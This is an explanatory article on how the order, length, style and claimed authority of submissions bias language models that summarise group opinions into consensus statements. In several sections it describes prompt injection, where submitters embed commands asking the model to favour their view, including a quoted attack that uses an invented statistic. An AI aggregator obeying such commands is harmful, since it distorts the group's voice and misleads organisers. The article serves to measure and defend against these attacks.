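# How the position, length and style of submissions affect what a language model makes of them collectively

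## How does a language model turn many submissions into one text?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can take in many people's written views on a question and produce a single text for the group. This may be a summary, a list of principles or a consensus statement, which is a text written to express what the group's members could jointly endorse. Each participant's text is a submission, and its author is the submitter. The aggregator is the language model together with its prompt and the other steps that turn the submissions into one output. Researchers usually test the technique on political questions, and governments could use it when they consult the public. Public input can also shape AI systems themselves. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of *Collective Constitutional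 AI* (Huang and colleagues, 2024), which drew principles for a language model from public input.

*habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session in which five people in the UK each wrote a short paragraph on whether voting should be compulsory. The Habermas Machine, a system built by Google DeepMind, then wrote a statement for the group. The winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but mainly opposed it. It also included a compromise that none of the five had put forward, which was that the government should invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout. The participants criticised the text, the system revised it, and by the end four of the five agreed that the government should not fine people who fail to vote.

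Unlike a vote, which can be recounted by hand, a model's text doesn't show how much each submission contributed to it. An experiment can at least show that the submissions matter. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) left out one or two of five opinions before their model wrote its statement, without telling the participants. People whose opinions were left out rated their agreement with the statement about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than people whose opinions were included. The two groups' ratings of its quality hardly differed.

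### Prompt, form and substance

A language model receives its task as a prompt, which is text that here contains the organiser's instructions, the question and the submissions, one after another. It writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The context window is the amount of text the model can take in at one time. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues kept to small groups partly because their prompt had room for only a handful of opinions. The largest context windows grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, according to an estimate in Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper, so a thousand short opinions can now fit in one prompt.

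Each submission has a position, which is its place in the order in which the model reads the texts, even if the organiser didn't choose that order. Because the submissions and the organiser's instructions both reach the model as text, the model may also act on a sentence that a submitter addresses to it, such as a request to give their view priority in the summary. Such a sentence is an embedded instruction, and security researchers call the technique prompt injection.

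Suppose that a member of the compulsory-voting group writes this:

> No. A fine for not voting hits poor people hardest, and people dragged to the polls will tick any box.

The same person could have written this instead:

> As someone who has advised on elections for twenty years, I respectfully oppose compulsory voting. A fine for not voting would fall most heavily on the citizens least able to pay it, and people who vote only to avoid the fine are liable to mark their ballots without considering the candidates.

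Both versions take the same stance (against) and give the same two reasons, careless votes and the burden on the poor. A submission's substance is its stance, reasons and evidence. Its form is everything else: position, length, tone, polish, claimed authority and any commands to the model. The longer version has 56 words, compared with 20 in the shorter one, is more formal and opens with a credential. If replacing one version with the other changed the group's statement, that change would be a form effect.

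The credential is hard to classify in this scheme. Twenty years of experience, if real, might be a good reason to believe the claim about careless voters. But the aggregator normally can't check it, and anybody can type the words, so claimed authority counts as form.

### Everything in one prompt

The simplest design puts all submissions into one prompt and asks for a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this design with 300 opinions from US participants on each of ten questions. Eighteen language models summarised sets of between 10 and 300 of these opinions. The researchers trained a small model on people's ratings and used it to score each summary against every opinion in its set. Average scores rose until the sets reached about 100 opinions and then levelled off, well before the context window was full.

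In a further test, the models received 1,000 opinions at once on each of two questions. Participants had also said whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans, and the summaries represented those who said yes less well than the others. The gap reached 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a question about tariffs and was about 0.02 for one about how AI changes people's lives. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* attributes this partly to the scarcity of such opinions and partly to their wording, since self-described minorities often wrote hesitantly, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". If hesitant wording itself makes an opinion less well represented, some of the apparent neglect of minority views is due to how they were written. But hesitation can also be part of a person's actual stance. Comparing groups of real opinions cannot separate these causes.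 That would require rewriting the same opinions in firmer words and running the model again.

### Batches, then a merge

When there are too many submissions to fit in one prompt, or too many for anyone to check the result, an organiser can split them into batches, have the model summarise each batch and then have it merge the summaries. Wu and colleagues used this method in 2021 to summarise whole books with a version of GPT-3 that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues proposed a similar method for deliberation, which they said still needed testing. In their example, a town's 1,000 residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The model would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, then among the ten clusters. Part of the proposal's appeal is that residents could inspect the statements at every level.

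When submissions are summarised in stages, a long or forceful paragraph at a table of ten competes with nine others instead of 999. Any influence it gains there carries over into the table's statement, and the prompt for the next stage no longer shows how many people each sentence represents. Omissions can also add up across tables. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents share a minority view and the organiser spreads them evenly, one to a table. If every table's statement omits its lone dissenter, a view held by a tenth of the residents never reaches the second stage.

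### Extracting and counting

Another design reduces each submission to a short record before the model writes anything. For the paragraph on compulsory voting, the record would be "against; burden on the poor; careless votes". The design is appealing because, ideally, both versions of the paragraph yield the same record. Ordinary software can count the records, and a model can write the final text from the counts without reading the originals. Online platforms such as Polis get countable data more directly, by having participants vote on one another's short statements. But Tessler and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that votes on separate statements can miss much of the reasoning behind people's views.

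The form of a submission can still affect the result during extraction. A rambling paragraph may yield five reasons where a terse one yields two, which gives its author more entries in the tally of reasons, though still only one in the tally of stances. The model may also assign the wrong stance to a sarcastic paragraph. If it labels and counts all the submissions in one prompt, instead of labelling each in its own prompt, position and embedded instructions can affect every record and the total, and the design loses much of its advantage over a plain summary. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, combines structured representations of opinions with a detector for embedded instructions and further training of the model to defend against submitters who try to redirect a consensus.

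### Drafting and ranking: the Habermas Machine

In the remaining design, a model writes many candidate statements and an election is held among them. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 participants in the UK. One round on one question takes about 15 minutes and runs as follows.

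1. The members of a group, usually five, each write a paragraph of 10 to 200 words in private. The average is 65.
2. A generative model reads the question and all the paragraphs and drafts candidate statements. Google DeepMind made it by training its earlier language model Chinchilla further on statements that participants had rated highly.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, takes one person's paragraph and one candidate and predicts how far that person would agree with it. Repeating this for every candidate gives a predicted ranking for each member.
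4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The participants see several such winners and rank them themselves. The Schulze method picks again.
6. The participants write critiques of the winning statement, the system produces revised statements by the same route, and the participants rank those too. Finally they choose between the initial and the revised winner.

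In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) used 16 candidates per simulated election and four winners for the participants to rank.

The Schulze method compares candidates in pairs, counting how many people rank A above B and how many rank B above A. A candidate that beats every other one wins. If the results form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method looks at chains of victories leading from one candidate to another and grades each chain by its weakest victory. A ranks above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest from B to A. DeepMind's researchers wanted a rule under which near-identical drafts would not split the vote, which is a real danger when one model writes all the drafts.

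Chooi and colleagues think the Schulze method is the wrong rule for finding common ground, because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. They also note that its protection against vote-splitting, strictly speaking, covers only exact copies. Their alternative guarantees influence to groups of every size. For example, if 30% of the participants all rank the same 70% of the possible statements above a given statement, that statement cannot win. In their tests on simulated preferences, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of this standard.

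To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each a mediator, who was trained and promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words on average against 105, and length affected how participants ranked and rated them. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Across three further sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the initial one in 64 to 68% of cases. Groups also moved towards agreement, as the gap between the shares of members on either side of an issue widened by about eight percentage points. The gap did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

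The same study measured how much weight minorities received. The researchers converted opinions and statements into numerical vectors, placed them on a line from "agree" to "disagree", and estimated how far each group statement leaned towards the minority. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the initial statements gave them a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. This is good evidence that the statements reflected members' stances. It doesn't show whether a terse member and an eloquent one on the same side had equal weight, because the measure compares only the two sides.

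The architecture limits where the form of a submission could have an effect. A submission's position can matter only in the generative model, because only that model reads all the opinions together. The reward model reads one opinion at a time, but the quality of the writing could still affect its predictions. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that it may misread people who struggle to articulate their views or who write in non-standard English. The simulated election would then rely on wrongly predicted votes and favour people who are more articulate. This is a serious concern because the team's ablation tests, which removed parts of the system in turn, found that the simulated election contributed most to winning people's endorsement.

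Other systems use different schemes, which changes how the position, length and style of submissions can affect the result. A prompt printed in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) has a model rank a whole list of candidates from one participant's viewpoint, so the order of the candidates may also matter. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, use GPT-4o both to write statements and to predict support for them, but their output is a set of statements that may contradict one another and must fit within a fixed total number of words. If nine people in ten hold one view, statements of that view should fill nine tenths of the space.

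### Where form can enter, and who controls it

| Design | Position | Length and style | Embedded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one prompt | Place among all submissions | Each text stands at full length beside all the others | Can reach the whole output |
| Batches, then a merge | Place within the batch, and the batch summary's place in the merge | Act within the batch and may carry over into its summary | Can reach the batch summary, and the final text if the summary repeats them |
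| Extracting and counting | No effect on extraction if each submission has its own prompt | Number of reasons found; errors in reading the stance | Can falsify the submitter's own record, and others' if they share a prompt |
| Drafting and ranking | Place in the drafting prompt | Wording of the drafts; accuracy of the predicted ranking | Can reach the drafts and the submitter's own predicted vote |

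These entries follow from how the designs work, but only experiments can show whether an effect occurs at a given point and how large it is. Submitters control the length and style of their texts and any instructions inside them. The organiser controls the position of the texts and which ones share a batch. If the organiser keeps the texts in order of arrival, a submitter who knows this can choose a position by sending early or late. Organisers can also limit what submitters control, as DeepMind did when it capped paragraphs at 200 words.

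### Judging and aggregating

Much of what researchers know about how models respond to order, length and tone comes from studies of language-model judges, which are models asked to score texts or choose the better of two. These findings are relevant to aggregation because the same model can do both jobs, reading people's texts in a prompt in much the same way. They apply most directly to drafting and ranking, which includes a judging step, although that step judges machine-written drafts rather than the submissions.

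Judging two answers is still very different from combining many submissions. A judge that wrongly favours the longer of two answers rejects the other entirely. An aggregator can use both texts, and the longer one might gain an extra clause, a stronger verb or no advantage at all. The instructions also differ. A judge is asked to assess merit, which detail may add, whereas an aggregator is asked to report what people think, and a well-argued paragraph is still one person's view. A preference between two texts may also vanish among 300, or grow if the model attends to only a few of them. Later steps, such as a vote by the participants, can remove a distortion from the final text or leave it in place.

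Research on aggregation also uses language models as judges to score the outputs. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* compared general-purpose models' scores with people's and found correlations no higher than 0.4. A model trained for the task did better, with an overall correlation of about 0.48 against roughly 0.20 for the best general-purpose model, but that is still only moderate agreement. If a scoring model rewards longer or smoother summaries, an experiment that relies on it may make an aggregator look fair when its summary is merely well written.

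## How can an effect of form be told apart from an effect of substance?

Suppose that an organiser runs the compulsory-voting group's paragraphs through an aggregator twice, first with the terse version of the paragraph against fines and then with the formal one. The second statement opposes compulsory voting more firmly. The rewording may have caused this, but the model might have written a firmer statement anyway, or the formal version might contain a point that the terse one lacks. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to compare averages over many runs and change only one thing between them:

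Form effect = E[Y | s, f₁, R] − E[Y | s, f₀, R]

Y is a number that describes the output, for instance 1 if the output supports a proposal and 0 if it doesn't. The substance of one submission is s, its plain form is f₀ and its altered form is f₁. R is everything else: the other submissions, their order, the prompt, the model and its settings. E is the expected value, the average over an unlimited number of runs. When Y is 1 or 0, this is the probability that the output supports the proposal. The effect of substance is the change in the expected value of Y when s changes and the form stays the same.

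*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) defines the effect similarly, as an average over pairs of texts that differ only in how strongly they show one feature. It also warns that changing one feature may change others. Position always has this problem, because moving one submission forward pushes at least one other back. The usual remedy is to try the submission in every position and shuffle the rest, so that the effects of particular neighbours average out.

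### Repeated runs on identical input

A language model normally chooses each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely piece, but its outputs still vary. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, attributes this variation to the way providers process requests together in batches. It cites a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. With software that removed the influence of the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

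Many such differences are only in wording. They are more likely to affect the stance when the model is nearly undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of variation was negligible when the probability of the next piece of text was near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. When a group is evenly divided, an aggregator's probability could fall in that middle range at the word that settles its stance.

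Temperature zero can also distort the size of an effect. Suppose the output's stance depends on one word, and restyling a submission raises the probability of "support" from 45% to 55%. At temperature zero, the output would switch from always opposing to always supporting. A larger rise, from 30% to 45%, wouldn't show at all. So it is better to test an aggregator at the settings the organiser will use, and to run it many times.

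Here is an invented test of that kind. An aggregator receives the same set of submissions 200 times, 100 times with the plain version of one paragraph and 100 times with a restyled version. The output supports the proposal in 30 of the first 100 runs and 45 of the second, so the estimated form effect is 15 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the whole test, is

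√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 2 to 28 points. This is reasonable evidence that restyling had some effect, but the effect could be trivial or very large. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs, or 400 per version. If the shares stayed at 30% and 45% with 400 runs each, the interval would be about 8 to 22 points.

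Counting changed outputs can make the effect of restyling look much larger in the same data. If the researcher pairs plain runs with restyled runs at random, the outputs will disagree in about 48% of pairs, but two plain runs would also disagree 42% of the time. Only the difference, about 6 percentage points, can be due to the restyling.

The same problem affects the misalignment rate, which is the share of paired runs in which the output's stance differs between the clean and the altered input. Gudiño-Rosero computes it only for pairs whose clean output matched the majority of the group. This filter is reasonable, because between 56% and 63% of the statements from four systems did not match the majority even without an attack. But it doesn't remove chance variation. If the majority in the invented example opposes the proposal, the filter keeps only clean runs that oppose it. Another clean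 run would still support the proposal 30% of the time and count as misaligned. Running every clean prompt twice would measure this baseline.

Running one question more times also provides no evidence about other questions. Gudiño-Rosero's 35,521 pairs come from only 62 policy questions, so they contain far fewer than 35,521 independent cases. Priest (2026) dealt with this problem in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, a study of how AI systems choose remedies for consumer complaints. Models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, imitating writers who differed in age, place, education and social class. To calculate the uncertainty, Priest resampled complaints together with all their versions, because 36 versions of one complaint are not 36 separate pieces of evidence.

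Averaging over many cases can hide effects that go in opposite directions. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had language models review 504 research papers, each rewritten in native-like and non-native-like English. For 11.1% of the papers, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted only the native-like version, and for 10.9% it accepted only the non-native-like version. Style made almost no difference on average, but the verdict changed for 22% of the papers. Some of those changes were surely due to chance, because this model's ratings of an unchanged paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points on a ten-point scale. A study of aggregation should report both the average shift and how much more often outcomes change than they do when the same input is repeated.

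### Checking that the rewrite has equal content

Researchers usually have a language model write the altered version of a text and tell it to keep every fact, but it may not do so. Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured how similar their rewrites were to the originals in meaning and vocabulary, and every score was above 0.99 out of 1. For a short opinion, such scores are weak evidence that the stance survived, because dropping one "not" reverses it and barely changes the vocabulary.

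Priest's check was stricter. Two models that had played no part in the decisions compared originals with rewrites, listed every factual difference and rated whether it could reasonably change the remedy. They were first tested on texts with deliberately altered facts, and caught at least 98% of them. One model then flagged a material change in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%, though they agreed little about which ones. When Priest excluded the flagged rewrites, GPT-4o-mini's decisions about paying money differed between two versions of the same complaint in 4.7% of comparisons, down from 5.0%, so altered facts could explain little of the disagreement. Submissions to a deliberation are often short enough for people to do this check themselves, by listing the reasons in each version without knowing which is the original.

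Even an accurate rewrite carries traces of the model that wrote it. Priest had two models each produce every version, and one of the systems tested gave a probability for each remedy. The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47% of the variation in that system's probability of a payment between versions of the same complaint. Effects of the imitated type of writer that held for both rewriting models accounted for only 1.6%. If Priest had compared the original complaints with one model's rewrites, that model's habits could easily have been mistaken for an effect of social class.

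One way is to compare two rewrites of the same text. *RATE* (2024), a study of the models that score answers during AI training, rewrites a text to change one feature and then rewrites the result to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites gave significantly different estimates of the feature's effect from comparing the original with a single rewrite. In tests of an aggregator, the same model should write both the plain and the altered submission, preferably in several wordings each.

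If such a test finds no effect, the researcher still needs to know that it could have detected one. Priest also changed facts that ought to matter, for example by adding a documented bank error, and all three systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to these changes as to the largest difference in style. That figure comes from decisions about individual complaints, so it doesn't apply to aggregation, but a researcher could use the same method there by reversing the stance of one submission to measure how far one person's opinion normally moves the output. If reversing the stance moves the output by 20 points and restyling the submission moves it by 15, the effect of style is three quarters as large as the effect of reversing the opinion.

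### A plain submission in place of an embedded instruction

A command to the model needs a different comparison, because it usually replaces or accompanies an opinion. In Gudiño-Rosero's tests, the attacking text overwrites one participant's paragraph. If a group has two members in favour of a policy and three against, overwriting an opponent's paragraph with a text that supports the policy makes the group appear to be three to two in favour. The aggregator's output might then switch to supporting the policy even if the aggregator ignored the command and counted the text only as an opinion.

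When a submission containing a command replaces one of the originals, the control is a plain submission with the same stance and similar length, placed in the same slot. The change in output between the original set and the control is the effect of substance, since one opinion has changed. The change between the control and the command is the effect of form. If the output supports the policy in 30% of runs with the original submission, 50% with the control and 80% with the command, then substance accounts for 20 of the 50 points and form for the other 30.

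The plain text should also repeat any reasons given in the attack. One of Gudiño-Rosero's attacking texts claims that 88% of analysts back the policy, then demands that the consensus statement reflect this. The closest control would keep the invented figure and drop the demand. Another version, with neither the figure nor the demand, would show how much the false evidence achieved by itself.

### Choosing what to measure

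The stance of the output is the easiest outcome to count and has the most obvious political meaning, but it misses any effect short of a reversal. A submission might get its point into the opening sentence, or push another person's reason out of the text, while the statement stays "against". The stance can also be mislabelled. Gudiño-Rosero's classifier, a small language model, matched GPT-4o's labels for 98% of 600 opinions, but those were individual people's paragraphs. A consensus statement that grants something to each side is harder to label, and the 98% figure doesn't measure how often the classifier labels such statements correctly.

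Measuring how similar the output is to each submission can detect smaller shifts, but the result depends on the measure. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, scored the same summaries of news articles in three ways. BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context, showed an effect of position. ROUGE-L, which looks for shared sequences of words, and SummaC, which estimates whether the source supports the summary's statements, showed no significant effect. Ma points out that SummaC gives low scores to summaries that leave out detail, so it may miss a subtle preference for one source.

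None of these measures shows whether the output endorses a view. The sentence "The group rejected the argument that fines hurt the poor" shares many words with a paragraph making that argument. Similarity scores can also mislead when the altered feature is style, because the submission being compared with the output changes too. If the aggregator wrote the same formal statement from both versions of the compulsory-voting paragraph, that statement would probably still score as more similar to the formal version. Researchers can avoid this by comparing both outputs with the same reference, such as a bare list of the submitter's reasons.

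Ratings by the participants come closest to measuring whether a consensus statement serves its purpose. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, people whose opinions were not among those summarised each wrote an opinion and scored from 1 to 5 how well a summary represented it. These scores measure how well a summary covers a view, but not how the model treated a particular submission. To measure that, the submitter has to rate the outputs from both versions without knowing which is which. The other members should rate them too, since an output that represents one person better may represent another worse. Raters may still favour fluent prose, and the invented test above would require each of five members to read 200 statements on one question.

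Automatic scores are a poor substitute for people's ratings. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), people's ratings of how appropriate summaries were correlated at only 0.37 with BERTScore. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) tested automatic measures and language-model judges against readers' satisfaction with summaries. The best reached 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A practical compromise is to track stance and whether each reason appears over hundreds of runs, and have the participants rate a small random sample of the outputs.

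### Length, citations and confidence

The definition assumes that form can change while substance stays the same. This is often unrealistic for length, because people who write more usually give more reasons. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) distinguishes a feature's isolated effect, with the rest of the text held constant, from its natural effect, which includes the effect of whatever tends to come with it. *Text-Transport* (2023) argues for the natural effect in some cases. Its example is optimism, which nearly always appears with positive emotion, so an effect of optimism alone would be hard to interpret.

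Somebody deciding whether to pad a paragraph needs to know the isolated effect of length, which is the form effect, while an organiser who wonders whether talkative participants dominate the statement needs the natural one. A researcher can separate form from substance by varying the number of words and the number of reasons independently. The two versions of the compulsory-voting paragraph give the same two reasons in 20 and 56 words. A third version could give four reasons in 16 words: "No: fines hit the poor, forced voters guess, courts would clog, and abstaining is a right." A fourth would spread the same four over 56 words. Comparing long and short versions with the same reasons isolates length, and comparing four reasons with two at 56 words isolates substance. The researcher has to decide beforehand what counts as a reason, because a story about a neighbour who couldn't pay the fine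 adds words but may also add evidence.

If a submission cites a real and relevant study of turnout, an aggregator that gives the point more weight may be responding to the evidence or only to the presence of a citation. To find out which, a researcher could state the same finding with no source, with the real source and with an invented source that looks equally respectable. Any weight that the invented source adds, compared with no source, is an effect of form. If the real source adds no more weight than the invented one, the aggregator is responding to the appearance of evidence.

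Confidence is even harder to separate from substance. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told their rewriting model to vary how cautiously the claims in a paper were stated, without changing the scope of the claims or the evidence. An automatic check of factual consistency gave the cautious versions 0.895 out of 1, the lowest score of any rewrite, and 0.935 once the researchers had removed the hedging and emphatic words. Some of what the check treated as altered content was therefore the hedging itself. Unlike a research paper, a two-sentence opinion has no data that stay the same however cautiously it is worded, and its hesitation may be part of the stance. The submitter is therefore the best judge of whether a firmer version is still their own opinion.

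## Does it matter where a submission stands in the pile?

Position is the easiest feature of form to test because a researcher can move a submission without rewriting it, and so doesn't have to check whether its meaning has changed. Researchers have tested position many times on language models that judge texts, but only a few times on models that combine them.

### Swapping two answers

The standard test gives a judge the same pair of answers twice, once with A first and once with B first. If only content matters, the same answer wins both times. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls a change of winner a position flip. Zheng and colleagues used the test in the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with human verdicts on which is better. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that studies from 2024 and 2025 found flip rates between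 25% and 50%.

Norman and colleagues tested newer models in March and April 2026. 17 judges flipped on an average of 9.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17.3% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. The table shows six of these judges. "Net preference" is how far the first answer's share of wins on MT-Bench was from 50%, in either direction.

| Judge | Net preference | Flips on MT-Bench | Flips on JudgeBench |
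|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Kimi K2.5 had almost no net preference for either position, but it changed its verdict on about one pair in ten when Norman and colleagues swapped the order, so its flips must have roughly cancelled out. Some of those flips were due to chance, because its verdicts also varied when a pair was repeated in the same order. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated input, so chance explains very little of its flip rate. Judged only on whether repeated runs agreed, it would have seemed the most reliable of the 17 models. Norman and colleagues turned off or restricted the models' step-by-step reasoning, and the figures might differ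 with unrestricted reasoning.

The same model can favour different positions in different studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, it tended to prefer the second. Order affected its verdict on 329 pairs, and it chose whichever answer came second in both orders on 273 of them and whichever came first on only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second position more strongly, choosing it both times on 794 of 908 such pairs and the first on only 1. Order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash on only 142 pairs, and it chose the second position both times on 68 and the first on 38. If a model's preference can reverse between two judging tasks, its preference as a judge is a poor guide to which position it will favour when it combines texts.

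Order seems to matter more when the choice is close or a matter of taste. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked eight judges to compare chatbot answers that contained advertising. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts were inconsistent when the answers swapped places, and the rate was 24.4% even for the best judge. Small models can do much worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped 1,120 pairs of answers and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Opinions on public policy have no answer key, so these results are probably a better guide to deliberation than the 2% flip rates on JudgeBench.

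### Three articles in six orders

An experiment in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) comes closer to aggregation. One language model read five other models' answers to a question and wrote a final answer. The results were better when the most accurate models' answers came last than when they came first, which suggests that the model gave more weight to what it read last. Sometimes it also helped to tell the model how accurate each source was, and in those cases it helped most when the order was random. The experiment shows which sources the model relied on when they conflicted, but its questions had correct answers. An aggregator also has to divide limited space among views that are all legitimate.

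Ma tested the division of space directly, using 120 news articles about abortion from six American outlets, arranged in 40 sets of three. Each set contained one article in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash received every set in all six possible orders and wrote an overview of 150 to 220 words each time. Its instructions were to write a neutral text that "fairly represents all sides".

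The overviews resembled the first article more closely than the second or third. An article's BERTScore was between 0.021 and 0.038 higher in first place than in the other two. Second and third place did not differ significantly, so the experiment found a primacy effect but no recency effect. Position accounted for about 7% of the total variation in scores (eta squared) for the neutral articles and those in favour of abortion rights, and about 4% for those against. Much of the remaining variation presumably comes from differences between the articles, which ranged from 300 to 1,600 words. Every article appeared in every place equally often, so those differences cannot have produced the effect of position, but they do make its share of the variation look smaller.

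The other two measures give some reason for caution. On ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, the effect for articles in favour of abortion rights narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.055 after correction for multiple tests). There was no sign of an effect for the other two stances, or for any stance on SummaC, which measures factual support. A gain of 0.03 on BERTScore is also hard to translate into anything a reader would notice. The overview could have borrowed an extra detail from the first article or adopted some of its framing. Ma did not measure whether the overviews' stance changed, and the experiment covers one model and one topic.

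### Ninety posts, grouped or mixed

Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, used shorter texts and more of them. They had seven models summarise 25 sets of 90 tweets in five sentences per set. Each set covered one topic and had 30 tweets each in African-American English, what the dataset calls Hispanic-aligned language, and White-aligned language. In one condition the three dialects were mixed together, and in the others the tweets were presented one dialect at a time.

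The researchers then measured how similar each summary was to each group's tweets. The table gives the results for BART, a 2019 summarising model, and Claude 3 Opus. Higher scores mean greater similarity.

| Order of the tweets | BART: White-aligned | BART: African-American | BART: Hispanic-aligned | Claude: White-aligned | Claude: African-American | Claude: Hispanic-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
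| White-aligned first | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| African-American first | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Hispanic-aligned first | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

BART's summaries favoured whichever group's tweets came first, but this effect disappeared when the tweets were mixed. Two other older models, LED and PRIMERA, behaved much the same way. Claude's scores hardly changed with the order. GPT-3.5 fell in between. The gap between its best- and worst-represented groups was 0.12 when the White-aligned tweets came first, but only 0.02 when the African-American ones did. The quality of the summaries stayed about the same in every order, so an organiser who checked only for coherence and readability would have missed the effect.

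A tweet's position could still have mattered in the mixed piles, even though the group scores were balanced. If a model drew mainly on the first ten tweets, those ten would come from all three groups, and the group scores would still look fair. Olabisi and Agrawal also counted how many words each summary shared with the tweet at each position, and found no notable preference for early tweets in the mixed condition. This is reassuring, but shared words are a crude measure, and each mixed set was tested in only one order, the one in the original dataset.

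This kind of grouping could easily happen in a real consultation. If an organisation emails its members on Monday and they all reply that evening, their submissions will be next to each other if the organiser keeps the pile in order of arrival. A model like BART would then favour them if they were early. Shuffling breaks up such blocks, and some researchers do it routinely. The UK data on consensus statements that Gudiño-Rosero used include about 20 random orderings of each group's opinions. *LaMSUM* (2024), a system for summarising reports of harassment, summarises several shuffled versions and combines the results by voting.

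### A thousand comments

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports the largest test of position in actual aggregation, using the two sets of 1,000 comments on tariffs and AI. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarised the first 500 comments in each set and then all 1,000. The researchers' trained scoring model rated how well the summaries represented each comment, and they averaged the ratings over blocks of 20 consecutive positions. The averages fluctuated along the list but did not consistently rise or fall for either model.

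The paper's introduction lists order bias among the systematic biases that the study identified, but the main text reports no meaningful sensitivity to order, and the measurements in the appendix agree with the main text. The measurements should take precedence over the introduction.

These results are weaker evidence than a swap test. The researchers generated several summaries of each list, but they do not describe reshuffling the comments between runs. If each comment kept its place, the score for places 301 to 320 reflects both the position and the 20 people whose comments were there. A strong trend across the whole list would still show up, because chance differences between 50 blocks of people are unlikely to hide it. But an advantage for one or two places could go unnoticed. If the first comment scored 0.2 higher than it would have elsewhere and the next 19 gained nothing, the average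 for the first block would rise by only 0.01.

The same data allow a more precise comparison. Comments 481 to 500 come last when the model reads 500 comments but fall in the middle when it reads 1,000. If they scored higher in the shorter list, relative to the other comments that both lists share, recency would be a likely explanation, because the comments are identical. However, the study reports only the overall trend in scores.

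### Lost in the middle

Researchers of long inputs have mostly studied how models perform worse when relevant material is in the middle. In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it was near the beginning or the end. In that study, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

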